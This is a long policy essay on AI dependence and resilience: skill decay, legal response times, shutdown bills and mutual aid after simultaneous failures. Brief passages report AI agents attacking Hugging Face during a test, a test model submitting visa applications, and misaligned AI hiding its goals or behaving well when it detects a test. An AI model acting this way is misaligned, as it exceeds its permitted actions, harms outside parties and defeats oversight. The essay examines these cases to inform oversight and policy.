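In March 2019, criminals encrypted computers across Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with about 35,000 employees, and demanded a ransom, which the company refused to pay. Workers ran machines by hand and used paper instead of screens, and some retired employees who remembered the old methods came back to help. After a week, most of the business that presses aluminium into shapes was producing 70 to 80 per cent of normal output, but the unit that made parts for buildings was almost at a standstill. Fully restoring the computers took months, and the attack cost the company tens of millions of dollars.

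These cases are encouraging because all four companies faced deliberate attacks rather than ordinary breakdowns. But the attacks were obvious. Ukrainian operators watched the breakers open on their screens, and Norsk Hydro received a ransom note. The workers also had machines they could run by hand. The retired employees' help was lucky, since nobody had to keep them available and in another ten years fewer of them would have been able to help.

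### What it costs to stay in practice

Bainbridge recommended letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or having them practise on a simulator if that was impossible. How often people need to practise depends on how quickly they forget. Suppose they lose half of their remaining trained accuracy every six and a half months, and each drill restores it completely. With a drill every three months, they would always keep at least about 73 per cent of the accuracy they gained in training. With a yearly drill, they would be down to 28 per cent just before the next one. If they instead lost the same amount every month, and still lost half in the first six and a half months, they would be down to 8 per cent. People who drill once a year may therefore be badly out of practice for much of the year, even if the drill satisfies an inspector.

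Drills take fairly little staff time. If a hospital gave 20 employees four days of practice a year, it would use 80 working days, a little over a third of one full-time job. A permanent standby crew of four would use about eleven times as much. But the crew would be ready at once, while the 20 employees would have to leave other work undone, perhaps for weeks.

A hospital could also have a different clerk order by hand for one ward each week. This would test the clerk, the forms, the telephone numbers and the suppliers' willingness to take a call. It would also show how long the work takes. If managers believed they could restore ordering in 7 days but a drill suggested 12, a hospital with 10 days of stock would expect to run out 2 days before ordering resumed, instead of having 3 days to spare.

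The service can get worse while people practise on real cases without AI. During the same months, doctors in the Polish centres found adenomas in about 3 more patients per 100 with the AI than without it. If the AI caused that difference, doctors working unaided missed growths they would have found with it. They could avoid this by examining each patient unaided first and then turning the AI on for a second look, though the examination would take longer.

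Simulators avoid the risk to patients, but they can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore wanted operators to learn general ways of solving problems instead of a fixed response to each fault. The pilots' results with the false altimeter support this. Bainbridge also thought that the most reliable automated systems might need the most investment in training, because their operators would get the least practice from ordinary failures. Managers would probably find that training budget the hardest to defend, since nobody would have had to take over for years.

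## How fast the law responds

A government could require hospitals and water companies to pay for this training, but it would have to act while they still employed people with skills to maintain. The resilience view relies on ordinary laws to limit dependence as it grows and on emergency laws to stop an AI that has gone wrong. Legislatures often take years to pass ordinary laws, but they have passed emergency laws within weeks.

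### The pacing problem

The pacing problem is the tendency of law and regulation to lag behind the technology they govern. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, argued in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011) that this happens because legislators often write laws as if technology will not change, and because legislatures, agencies and courts have themselves become slower. A 1986 US law, for example, let the authorities obtain emails without a judge's warrant if the messages had been stored for more than 180 days. Storage was expensive then, so people had presumably abandoned any message they left on a server for six months. People later began keeping email for decades, but Congress had still not repealed the rule in 2016.

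Passing laws earlier is also difficult, for a reason David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma. One of his examples was the car. In the early twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time people understood the other problems, they had built their towns around driving.

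Dependence on AI could create the same dilemma. In the first year after a hospital automated its drug orders, a law requiring it to keep four clerks practiced at ordering by hand would cost little, but the law's supporters would have no accident to point to. Ten years later they might have one, but the clerks would be gone. Collingridge advised preferring technologies whose mistakes people can find and correct cheaply. A manual fallback makes mistakes with AI cheaper to correct, because a hospital that has one can go back to ordering drugs by hand.

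### The EU AI Act

The European Union started early. The European Commission proposed its AI Act 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the act |
| December 2023 | Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text |
| 1 August 2024 | The act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on a few uses of AI begin to apply |
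| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Original date for most duties on high-risk systems |
| 2 December 2027 | New date for those duties |
| 2 August 2028 | New date for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

The EU's AI Act took 1,198 days to go from proposal to entry into force. METR estimated in January that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 131 days. At that rate, it would grow more than 500-fold over the same period. The original proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT, so legislators had to add them during the negotiations.

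The EU has postponed the duties in its AI Act that matter most for dependence on AI. Developers of high-risk systems, which include AI used as a safety component in running water, gas and electricity supplies, will have to design them so that a person can oversee and stop them. These duties will now apply more than six and a half years after the European Commission proposed them. The act still won't require a water company to keep staff who can run the supply without AI.

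The postponement was fairly quick. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the duties would have begun. The EU therefore took about eight months to change a major law when it had a firm deadline and the change eased the demands on companies.

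### Existing law and the case for waiting

Some legal scholars think the pacing problem is exaggerated. Lyria Bennett Moses argued in *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) that new technology causes a few specific kinds of legal problem, such as uncertainty about how a rule applies, or a rule that covers too much or too little. Most existing law still works. In 2024, for instance, a Canadian tribunal used the ordinary law on careless statements to order Air Canada to compensate a customer after its chatbot misinformed him about refunds.

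Existing law can also be applied quickly. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, ten days after a leak at the company. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later, after making changes. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023) found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub, a code-sharing site, fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. They also found that more Italians began using tools to get around the block.

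In 2026, President Trump and the head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, similarly said they would strictly enforce existing law against AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). But much existing law makes companies pay for harm after they have caused it. The prospect of paying encourages them to take care, but compensation would be of little use after a takeover.

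Other critics argue that delay can be wise because early rules may be bad. A British law of 1865 required someone carrying a red flag to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle, and Parliament took 31 years to abolish the 4 mph limit that went with it. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a broad bill on advanced AI. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that the bill set strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether people were using the model where mistakes would be dangerous.

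A simple calculation shows when waiting makes sense. Let *q* be the probability that a rule will turn out to be necessary, *K* the cost of imposing it now, and *E* the extra cost of imposing it late, including harm in the meantime. A government that acts now pays *K* for certain. One that waits pays *K* + *E* if the rule proves necessary and nothing otherwise, so waiting is cheaper if

*q* < *K* / (*K* + *E*)

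If acting late doubles the cost, waiting is cheaper when the rule has less than a 50 per cent chance of being needed. If acting late costs 20 times as much, that threshold falls to 5 per cent. *E* grows with dependence, because the government would have to rebuild the alternatives it had let disappear. The calculation assumes that waiting reveals whether the rule is needed, which it might not do if a misaligned AI hid its goals.

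### Emergency laws

Legislatures work much faster in a crisis. The table counts the days from an obvious trigger to the day each measure became law.

| Law | Trigger | Became law | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| USA Patriot Act | September 11 attacks, 2001 | 26 October 2001 | 45 |
| US bank rescue | Bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers, 15 September 2008 | 3 October 2008 | 18 |
| UK Coronavirus Act | World Health Organization (WHO) declares a pandemic, 11 March 2020 | 25 March 2020 | 14 |
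| US CARES Act (Covid-19 relief) | WHO declares a pandemic, 11 March 2020 | 27 March 2020 | 16 |
| EU gas-demand regulation | Russia cuts Nord Stream 1 to 40 per cent, 16 June 2022 | 5 August 2022 | 50 |

All five were far faster than the AI Act, but even the fastest took 14 days, four days longer than a hospital's 10-day supply of drugs would last.

These figures depend heavily on which event the count starts from. The UK confirmed its first Covid-19 cases on 31 January 2020, 54 days before the Coronavirus Act became law. Russia invaded Ukraine 162 days before the EU adopted its gas regulation. Bear Stearns, another large investment bank, had collapsed six months before Lehman Brothers. Counting from when almost everyone accepted that there was an emergency leaves out the time people took to accept it, which might be the longest part with a hostile AI.

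The table also leaves out crises that produced no law. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. The facts were clear, but a bill to extend background checks on gun buyers failed in the Senate four months later. Congress didn't pass a major gun safety law until June 2022, a month after another school massacre.

### From signature to effect

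A signed law may change nothing for weeks or months. The US Treasury made its first investments in large banks on 28 October 2008, 25 days after President Bush signed the financial rescue law. Banks did not have to carry out the Patriot Act's new identity checks until October 2003, almost two years after the act became law.

The CARES Act paid most Americans up to $1,200 each, and the first electronic payments arrived in mid-April 2020, a little over two weeks after it became law. Its extra unemployment benefits were harder to deliver because they went through state offices, some of which had very old computers. In April New Jersey's governor appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959, because the state was short of people who understood the computers that had to pay out the benefits.

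The EU's gas regulation shows how hard it can be to tell what a law achieved. Member states promised to try to cut their gas use by 15 per cent between August 2022 and March 2023, and they saved more than that. But the target was voluntary, prices were extremely high, and Germans were finding substitutes before the regulation took effect.

### Orders under existing powers

Governments can move faster when they already have the authority to act. About an hour after the first plane hit the World Trade Center on September 11, 2001, the Federal Aviation Administration ordered all civilian aircraft over the United States to land. Air traffic controllers brought down about 4,500 aircraft and had almost cleared the sky by early afternoon.

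Regulators also grounded the Boeing 737 MAX quickly, if we count from the second crash. The first crash, of a Lion Air flight in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killed 189 people. Nine days later, the FAA told airlines to remind pilots how to respond if the aircraft's nose kept pushing down, and Boeing began working on a software fix. In December the FAA estimated in an internal analysis that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix.

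On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day, the EU on 12 March and the United States on 13 March. The US regulator, the FAA, acted three days after this crash but 135 days after the first 737 MAX crash. It had the legal power to ground the aircraft throughout, and used it after a second, similar crash made the problem much harder to explain away.

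Airlines could also manage without the 737 MAX. They had fewer than 400 of the aircraft worldwide, and Southwest, the largest American operator, had 34 in a fleet of about 750. Airlines cancelled some flights and used other aircraft for the rest, so regulators could keep the 737 MAX grounded for 20 months. If every airline had flown only the 737 MAX, grounding it would have stopped air travel, and regulators might well have waited for a third crash. Similarly, a regulator with full authority to shut down an AI might hesitate to do so if the AI ran most of a country's hospitals.

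### What made speed possible

Each of the fast cases followed an event that politicians could not ignore. The House of Representatives rejected the bank rescue on 29 September 2008, share prices plunged, and the House passed a revised version four days later.

Officials also usually had earlier plans, drafts or legal powers to work from. In April 2008, the US Treasury drafted a plan for a bank rescue called "Break the Glass". British officials had drafted much of the Coronavirus Act years earlier for a flu pandemic, and ministers imposed the first lockdown in England under a 1984 public health law. US officials had wanted several of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers before 2001. Under the EU treaties, national ministers could adopt the gas regulation without the European Parliament, and they did so 16 days after the Commission proposed it.

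The orders went to organisations that could carry them out, such as airlines, banks and tax offices. A regulator can ground an aircraft because it knows where to find every airline and can revoke its licence. An order to stop a misaligned AI would achieve much less if copies were running on computers that nobody had identified.

Governments kept working, sometimes with difficulty. Letters containing anthrax closed congressional offices in October 2001, but Congress still passed the Patriot Act that month. A legislature that relied on a hostile AI for its communications and legal drafting might not manage as well.

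Legislating quickly also has drawbacks. Many members of Congress voted for the Patriot Act without reading it. Congress set some of the act's surveillance powers to expire after four years so that a later Congress would have to review them, but the later Congress made most of them permanent.

### The response to the Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 tested how governments respond to a smaller shock. OpenAI's agents attacked the company between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its own role on 21 July. The table lists the main official and company steps, along with one executive order from June.

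| Date in 2026 | Step | Legally binding? | Under way before the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive order on government access to new models | No | Yes |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | No | No |
| 9 September | California passes two laws on AI auditors | Yes, for auditors | Yes |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | No | No |
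| 9 October | White House task force demands that companies report incidents | Unclear | No |
| 14 October | FTC demands documents from OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes | Disputed |
| 3 December | Companies and the White House set dates under the accord | No | No |

The companies acted first. OpenAI announced its pause 28 days after it disclosed its role, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. At the end of August Anthropic said it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training. In September OpenAI restricted its most capable models again after another incident. A company can pause or resume work like this whenever it likes, without a hearing or a vote.

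Newsom signed California's two laws 50 days after OpenAI's disclosure, but legislators had already introduced both bills in early 2025. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* explains that the legislature passed dozens of AI and privacy bills on 31 August because its session ended that day. The incident may have helped the two bills, but they would have come up for a decision at about that time anyway.

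California's new AI laws will also take a long time to have much effect. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may check whether an AI company's controls comply with state law, but no company has to hire one, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued an order that brought some of their deadlines forward by about a year. In the meantime, an older state law, SB 53, may matter more. California has had it since 2025, and it requires some developers to report critical safety incidents and publish their safety frameworks, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

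The federal government relied mostly on voluntary measures. The June order invited developers to give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them more widely. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* points out that the order expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing. Under the September accord, companies promised to monitor their models, have an internal team and an outside auditor check the monitoring, and have a board committee oversee both. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that it contains no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance.

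### Since October

A faster legal response can't make up for time lost before anyone in government knows about a problem. The president announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. In its first case, Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October that one of its test models had submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August. The next day, the task force declared that all AI companies must report such incidents immediately and fix the problem. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, adds that the task force's statement included no penalty for failing to comply. The government responded within a day of hearing about the problem, but the first application was by then about five months old. The report on the Medicare portal case had also taken months to reach the Australian government.

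The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers but did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

The FTC's demands of 14 October legally oblige Anthropic and OpenAI to hand over documents about safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, but not to change or withdraw a model. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that each demand ran to more than 50 pages. The demands came 85 days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* dates the start of the inquiry to the summer, while an earlier report in Axios said it had begun before OpenAI's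 disclosure.

On the same day, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. They relied on existing consumer protection laws, which supports the view that regulators don't always need new ones. But their complaint was about how OpenAI had described its product, not agents attacking another company.

The accord got its first deadlines on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to aim for a board committee to review compliance by 31 January 2027. If they meet the first deadline, the auditors will be in place about five months after the incident.

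### Bills that Congress has not passed

Congress had passed no law on the safety of advanced AI by 3 December, 135 days after OpenAI's disclosure. The FAA took the same number of days to ground the 737 MAX after its first crash.

On 23 July, two days after the disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of a draft from June. It would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that presented "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*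 (2026). Either bill would give a department something like the FAA's power over aircraft.

The Kill Switch Act might not have covered the incident that prompted it. As introduced, it applies to systems that companies offer to others and to incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face attack began in one of OpenAI's tests, with an unreleased model. Legislators could correct this before passing the bill, but they might not have time if they wrote it during a crisis. The bill also gives Homeland Security 90 days to issue rules. Even if Congress passed it in 16 days, as it did the CARES Act, companies might not know exactly what they had to do for more than three months.

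A bill introduced on 10 November would require the National Security Agency to review powerful models before their release. According to MeriTalk, the agency would have 30 days, with the option of 30 more, and the company could release the model if the agency missed the deadline. This would prevent a slow agency from blocking a product indefinitely, but a model too complicated to assess in 60 days could go on sale unassessed, whereas an airliner can't enter service until the FAA has certified it.

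Congress moved slowly for several reasons. The attack killed nobody and left most people's lives unchanged, so it was a much weaker trigger than those in the table of emergency laws. President Trump opposed anything that might hold the industry back. Members also disagreed about whether federal rules should replace state ones, and there were elections on 3 November. Not every proposal was a response to the attack. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites reports that senators from both parties were negotiating a safety bill largely because an Anthropic researcher had resigned in protest.

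Supporters of the resilience view could fairly reply that four and a half months is too soon to judge. Democrats won control of both houses, and many want to legislate in 2027. In a September poll, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new House group plans to act as a rapid-response body when AI systems malfunction. The unpassed bills may be useful later, as the Treasury's plan was in 2008.

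Restrictions on selling advanced chips to China show how much a finished draft can speed up legislation. Legislators had worked on three such bills for months when a scandal broke on 29 October over the chipmaker Nvidia's links to China. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that, 35 days later, the last senator whose approval they needed agreed to put the bills, almost unchanged, into the annual defence act. The bills were not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century. To have a shutdown power ready for the next AI incident, legislators would need a text that both parties had already accepted. In early December they still had no clear consensus on what it should contain, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*.

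## When everything fails at once and no outside help comes

Suppose Congress did agree on a shutdown power, and the government used it on a popular model. Every hospital, port and water company that relied on the model would lose it on the same day. This would be a simultaneous failure, the loss of many functions or regions at once, usually from a shared cause. Most disasters damage only part of a country, and people from the rest of it come to help. Much of the evidence for the resilience view comes from recoveries like these, so the strength of that view depends on how much the recoveries relied on help from places that were still working.

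### How neighbours help

After a storm, an American electricity company can borrow workers from other companies under mutual aid agreements. The helpers come from parts of the country without major outages and bring specialised equipment, according to *2017 Hurricane Season* (2019), a report by GAO, the audit office that works for Congress.

US states help each other through the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, which grew out of an agreement among southern states after Hurricane Andrew devastated southern Florida in 1992. After its governor declares an emergency, a state asks for what it needs, and it later repays the states that sent help. The compact settles several questions in advance that could otherwise cause delay. For example, a nurse licensed in one state is also treated as licensed in the state she goes to help.

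GAO's *Emergency Management Assistance Compact* (2007) shows how much states came to rely on help from other states. New York asked for 26 people through the compact after the September 11 attacks. About 66,000 went to the Gulf Coast after hurricanes Katrina and Rita in 2005, roughly 46,500 of them National Guard troops. On 10 September 2005, people sent through the compact made up 52 per cent of out-of-state personnel responding to Katrina.

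Some of this help went to waste at first. Local officials in southern Mississippi didn't know that teams from Florida and New York were coming, and a National Guard unit from South Carolina lost time waiting for local authorities to assign it work. Outside workers need a functioning local administration to direct them.

Electricity companies relied just as heavily on outsiders. Katrina cut power to every customer of Mississippi Power, which had about 1,250 employees. The company brought in roughly 11,000 workers from elsewhere and restored power within 12 days to everyone who could receive it.

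The U.S. Department of Energy's *Comparing the Impacts of Northeast Hurricanes on Energy Infrastructure* (2013) gives figures for two later storms. Hurricane Irene cut power to 6.69 million customers in 2011, and 50,000 mutual aid workers helped to restore it. Hurricane Sandy and a smaller storm that followed cut power to 8.66 million in 2012, and 67,000 mutual aid workers helped. Both times there was about one outside worker for every 130 customers who lost power. But utilities needed 5 days to reconnect 95 per cent of customers after Irene and 10 days after Sandy, partly because Sandy did more damage. On Long Island, Sandy damaged 4,500 utility poles, five times as many as Irene.

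Companies have come to count on this help. In Claims Journal's *Utilities Lack Personnel to Handle Next Storm* (2013), the consultant Gregg Edeson explains that utilities try to employ enough people for ordinary storms and rely on mutual aid for the storm that comes once in a century. New York's Con Edison used 5,600 outside workers after Sandy. Relying on mutual aid makes sense for each company, but if they all cut their staff, there are fewer workers for anyone to borrow. Similarly, two hospitals in the same city might each let their ordering clerks go because they were counting on the other's.

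### One repair team for three failures

In a simple example with invented numbers and no outside help, a city's water supply, pharmacies and payment system can each run for 10 days after losing their AI (their time to survive), and a team of specialists needs 7 days to restore any one of them (its time to recover). If only one fails, the team restores it with 3 days to spare.

If all three fail on the same day and the city has one team, the team restores the first on day 7, the second on day 14 and the third on day 21. The second function is therefore down for 4 days and the third for 11. If two more teams arrive from outside on the first day, all three are restored on day 7 and no function goes down.

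When the three functions failed together, the second and third repairs had to wait their turn, though no repair became any harder. A margin calculated for one function at a time leaves out that wait, so each of the three managers could truthfully have told the city that they had 3 days to spare.

The city could save more functions without hiring anyone. The team could save two of the three if reserves lasted 14 days or if each repair took 5 days. If the failures came a week apart, it could save all three.

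Simchi-Levi and colleagues noted in their work with Ford that backup suppliers become congested when several firms turn to them. In the earlier example, a second supplier that could provide 50 units a day made a company's stock last 12 days instead of 6. If four companies in the same position share those 50 units, each gets 12.5 a day, and its stock lasts just under 7 days, less than a day longer than with no backup.

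Mutual aid becomes scarcer in a similar way. Imagine a country of equal regions where each unaffected region can lend a tenth of its skilled workers. If a share *s* of the regions fails, the help that reaches each of them, as a fraction of its own workforce, is

0.1 × (1 − *s*) / *s*

| Share of regions that fail | Outside workers for every 100 local ones |
|---|---|
| 5% | 190 |
| 10% | 90 |
| 25% | 30 |
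| 50% | 10 |
| 90% | 1 |

When the failure spreads from 5 to 50 per cent of the country, ten times as many regions need help and each gets a nineteenth as much help. Even Sandy, one of the worst storms in American history, cut off only about 6 per cent of the country's electricity customers, which puts it near the top of the table.

### When help was scarce

In September 2017, Hurricane Irma left 70 per cent of Puerto Rico's electricity customers without power, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Puerto Rico*. Two weeks later Hurricane Maria knocked out the whole grid. The island's power company took about 11 months to restore electricity to everyone who could safely receive it.

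That autumn, three hurricanes and the California wildfires created what GAO's *2017 Hurricanes and Wildfires* (2018) calls unprecedented demand for federal assistance. The federal disaster agency ran short of staff and had to send people already working on other disasters, according to a summary of GAO's findings in the University of Toledo's *Initial Observations on the Federal Response and Key Recovery Challenges*.

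But scarcity was only part of the problem. GAO reports that the power company was insolvent, with about $9 billion of debt, and had stopped clearing vegetation around its lines. Crews and materials had to reach an island. The company didn't ask mainland utilities for mutual aid until about six weeks after the storm, and the industry sent additional crews only in January. The mainland was still working and eventually sent a lot of help, including more than 2,300 emergency generators, compared with the previous record of 310 after Katrina. Maria is therefore better evidence that outside help can arrive slowly than of what happens when none comes.

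The shortage of medical supplies in spring 2020 came closer to that. States had told GAO in 2007 that they probably could not turn to the compact in an influenza pandemic. The coronavirus pandemic created the same difficulty, since every state wanted masks and ventilators for its own hospitals. In early March the US health department said that the national stockpile held about 1 per cent of the masks the country would need in a severe year-long pandemic. States bid against each other for the same shipments, but until factories could make more masks, higher bids mostly changed who got them. Germany banned most exports of protective equipment, and on 10 March Italy's ambassador to the European Union complained that no member state had answered his country's request for masks.

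Even then, the worst weeks came at different times in different places, which helped in the same way that spread-out failures help a single repair team. California lent 500 ventilators to other states in early April, when its own hospitals had some to spare. German hospitals took in Italian patients. China, which had made about half the world's masks before the pandemic, exported them in large numbers once its first outbreak had subsided.

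A government withdrawing a suspect AI could try shutting it down in one region at a time, so that the other regions could help. But the AI would still be running elsewhere in the meantime, which might be too dangerous if it was hostile.

### Restarting the Iberian grid

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the electricity grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost power. The official inquiry, summarised in *28 April 2025 Blackout* by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, found that many factors had combined to raise the voltage too fast. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains that generators disconnected when the voltage got too high, and each disconnection pushed it higher. Automatic systems cut off some customers to save the rest, as intended, but they were built mainly for power shortages and could not stop a collapse caused by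 rising voltage.

Most power stations need electricity to start, so operators can't simply switch a dead grid back on. They can bring in power from a neighbouring grid or do a black start, which begins with the few stations able to start on their own. Either way, they restore a small area first and then use its power to restart the next. ENTSO-E (2025) published a preliminary timeline.

| Time | Step |
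|---|---|
| 12:44 | Power returns on a line from France to Spain |
| 13:04 | Power returns on the link between Morocco and Spain |
| By about 13:30 | Several Spanish hydroelectric stations begin black starts |
| 16:11 and 17:26 | Two Portuguese stations start, after failed attempts |
| 18:36 | A first line from Spain reaches Portugal and speeds up its recovery |
| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid is complete |
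| About 04:00 | Spain's transmission grid is complete |

The first outside power arrived 11 minutes after the collapse, while Portugal's first successful black start (a restart without outside power) took more than three and a half hours. Black start attempts also failed in several parts of Spain, including Galicia, Cantabria and Andalusia, so operators had to bring in power from neighbouring zones. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reports that 99.95 per cent of demand had been restored by 07:00 the next day.

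Some of the black starts in Spain and Portugal worked, so the two countries might well have recovered alone, but probably more slowly. It's hard to say how much more slowly. The rest of the European grid suffered no significant disturbance, so we can't tell from this blackout what would have happened if France had lost power too.

The restart does suggest that a little outside help can start a much larger recovery. France didn't have to supply all of Spain, because each area that regained power could help restart the next. People could spread skills in a similar way if a few experienced clerks from an unaffected country each trained ten others. But training takes longer than energising a power line, and a hospital with 10 days of drugs could not wait for many rounds of training.

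### When two services need each other to restart

Some services depend on each other. Engineers need telephones to coordinate repairs to the power grid, and telephone networks need power. Batteries and generators keep the networks running for a while, so this dependence causes trouble only if restoring power takes longer than the backup lasts.

Suppose restoring a grid takes 12 hours with working telephones and five times as long without them. If the telephones' batteries last 12 hours, the engineers finish just in time. If they last 8 hours, a third of the work remains when the telephones fail, and it takes another 20 hours. The blackout then lasts 28 hours, 16 hours longer than it would have with four more hours of battery.

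Something like this happened in Spain and Portugal, where the main grid operators could still talk to each other, but voice communications failed at local distributors and power stations. This slowed efforts to restore power. According to Power Magazine, the inquiry recommends at least 24 hours of communications that don't rely on public networks.

Fuel and electricity also depended on each other after Sandy. Fuel terminals and petrol stations around New York lost power, and repair crews needed fuel for their trucks. The U.S. Department of Energy reported that more than nine days after the storm, deliveries from the terminals in New York Harbor were only 61 per cent of normal. Flooding caused some of the shortfall, so it isn't clear how much the crews' need for fuel delayed repairs.

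Software can create the same problem inside a single company. In October 2021 a mistake during maintenance disconnected Facebook's data centres from each other and the internet. The engineers' diagnostic tools depended on the same network, so the company had to send people to the data centres, where security measures slowed them down. Its services were offline for about six hours.

AI could add more of these circles. Grid engineers might locate faults using an AI that runs in a data centre powered by the grid. A telephone company might need its own AI to reroute calls around the damage. Each organisation could have a sensible emergency plan that relied on the other working, and neither would discover the problem by testing its plan alone. Once people know about a circle, they may be able to break it at any one point. Grid engineers with radios and a printed map of the network could restore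 power to the telephone company, which could then help everyone else.

### Whether an AI failure would leave the means of recovery intact

Sceptics can reply that hurricanes are a poor guide to losing an AI. A hurricane brings down power lines, blocks roads and drives people from their homes. Many of Puerto Rico's repair workers were dealing with the storm's effects themselves. If a government switched off an AI, the pumps, roads and staff would still be there, so each town would need less outside help. Countries also adopt AI at different rates, and those that used little of it could help the others.

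The CrowdStrike outage supports the first part of this reply. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while other airlines recovered sooner. Most organisations were working again within days, even though the failure was global and few of them could borrow technicians from elsewhere.

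However, CrowdStrike's customers knew what was wrong, had a short procedure to fix it, and went back to using the same software. Fewer than 1 per cent of Windows computers crashed. People who shut down a misaligned AI could not go back to using it. They might lose most of an important input, which is much harder to replace than a small part of one. A hostile AI might also damage equipment before anyone stopped it, as the hackers did in Ukraine.

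Uneven adoption of AI across countries might help less than it seems, because a country that uses little AI may be poor and have few specialists to spare. Its pharmacists may not speak the right language or know the local drug codes, and the American compact recognises only its members' licences. Goods are easier to share. A country that still ran its drug factories without AI could ship medicines abroad, as China shipped masks.

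How far the reply holds depends largely on *s*, the share of regions that would fail together. People could estimate *s* with better records. Two hospitals may buy scheduling software from different companies without knowing that both products use the same AI model. To find such links, a government would need a register that traced each essential service through its suppliers to the underlying model. The register should also record whether each service could switch to another model and how quickly.

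It would need to include cloud providers too. In October 2025 a fault at Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted companies around the world, including British banks. If two rival AI models run in the same data centres, a fault there could stop both, so a hospital that paid for the second as a backup would have neither.

Even models in separate data centres might share a flaw, for instance because their developers trained them on similar data. Researchers can test for this by giving the models the same tasks and counting how often they fail together. If two models each fail on 10 per cent of tasks and fail together on 8 per cent, the second succeeds on only two in ten of the tasks the first one fails, compared with nine in ten if they failed independently. Such tests reveal less about misalignment, because a misaligned model might behave well whenever it detected signs of a test.

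Finally, a government would need to know how many people could still do the work without AI, where they were, and how many of them their employers could spare. If a bad failure affected a tenth of the country's hospitals, the rest could probably send enough clerks and drugs to keep them going, but if it affected nine-tenths, each hospital would have to rely almost entirely on its own staff and the supplies it had in stock.

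## Whether AI speeds adaptation more than it deepens dependence

If managers at such a hospital shut down one AI system, another might still find the fault, write replacement software or train new clerks much faster than people could alone. Optimists hope that AI will shorten recovery by more than dependence lengthens it, and will also help people prepare.

### Time to prepare

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, notes that the most capable model costs more to train each year, but the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls fast. She says that a task that first needs a world-class computing cluster often needs only a gaming chip in a laptop a couple of years later. She calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread an *adaptation buffer*, when people know what attackers will soon be able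 to do and can strengthen their defences.

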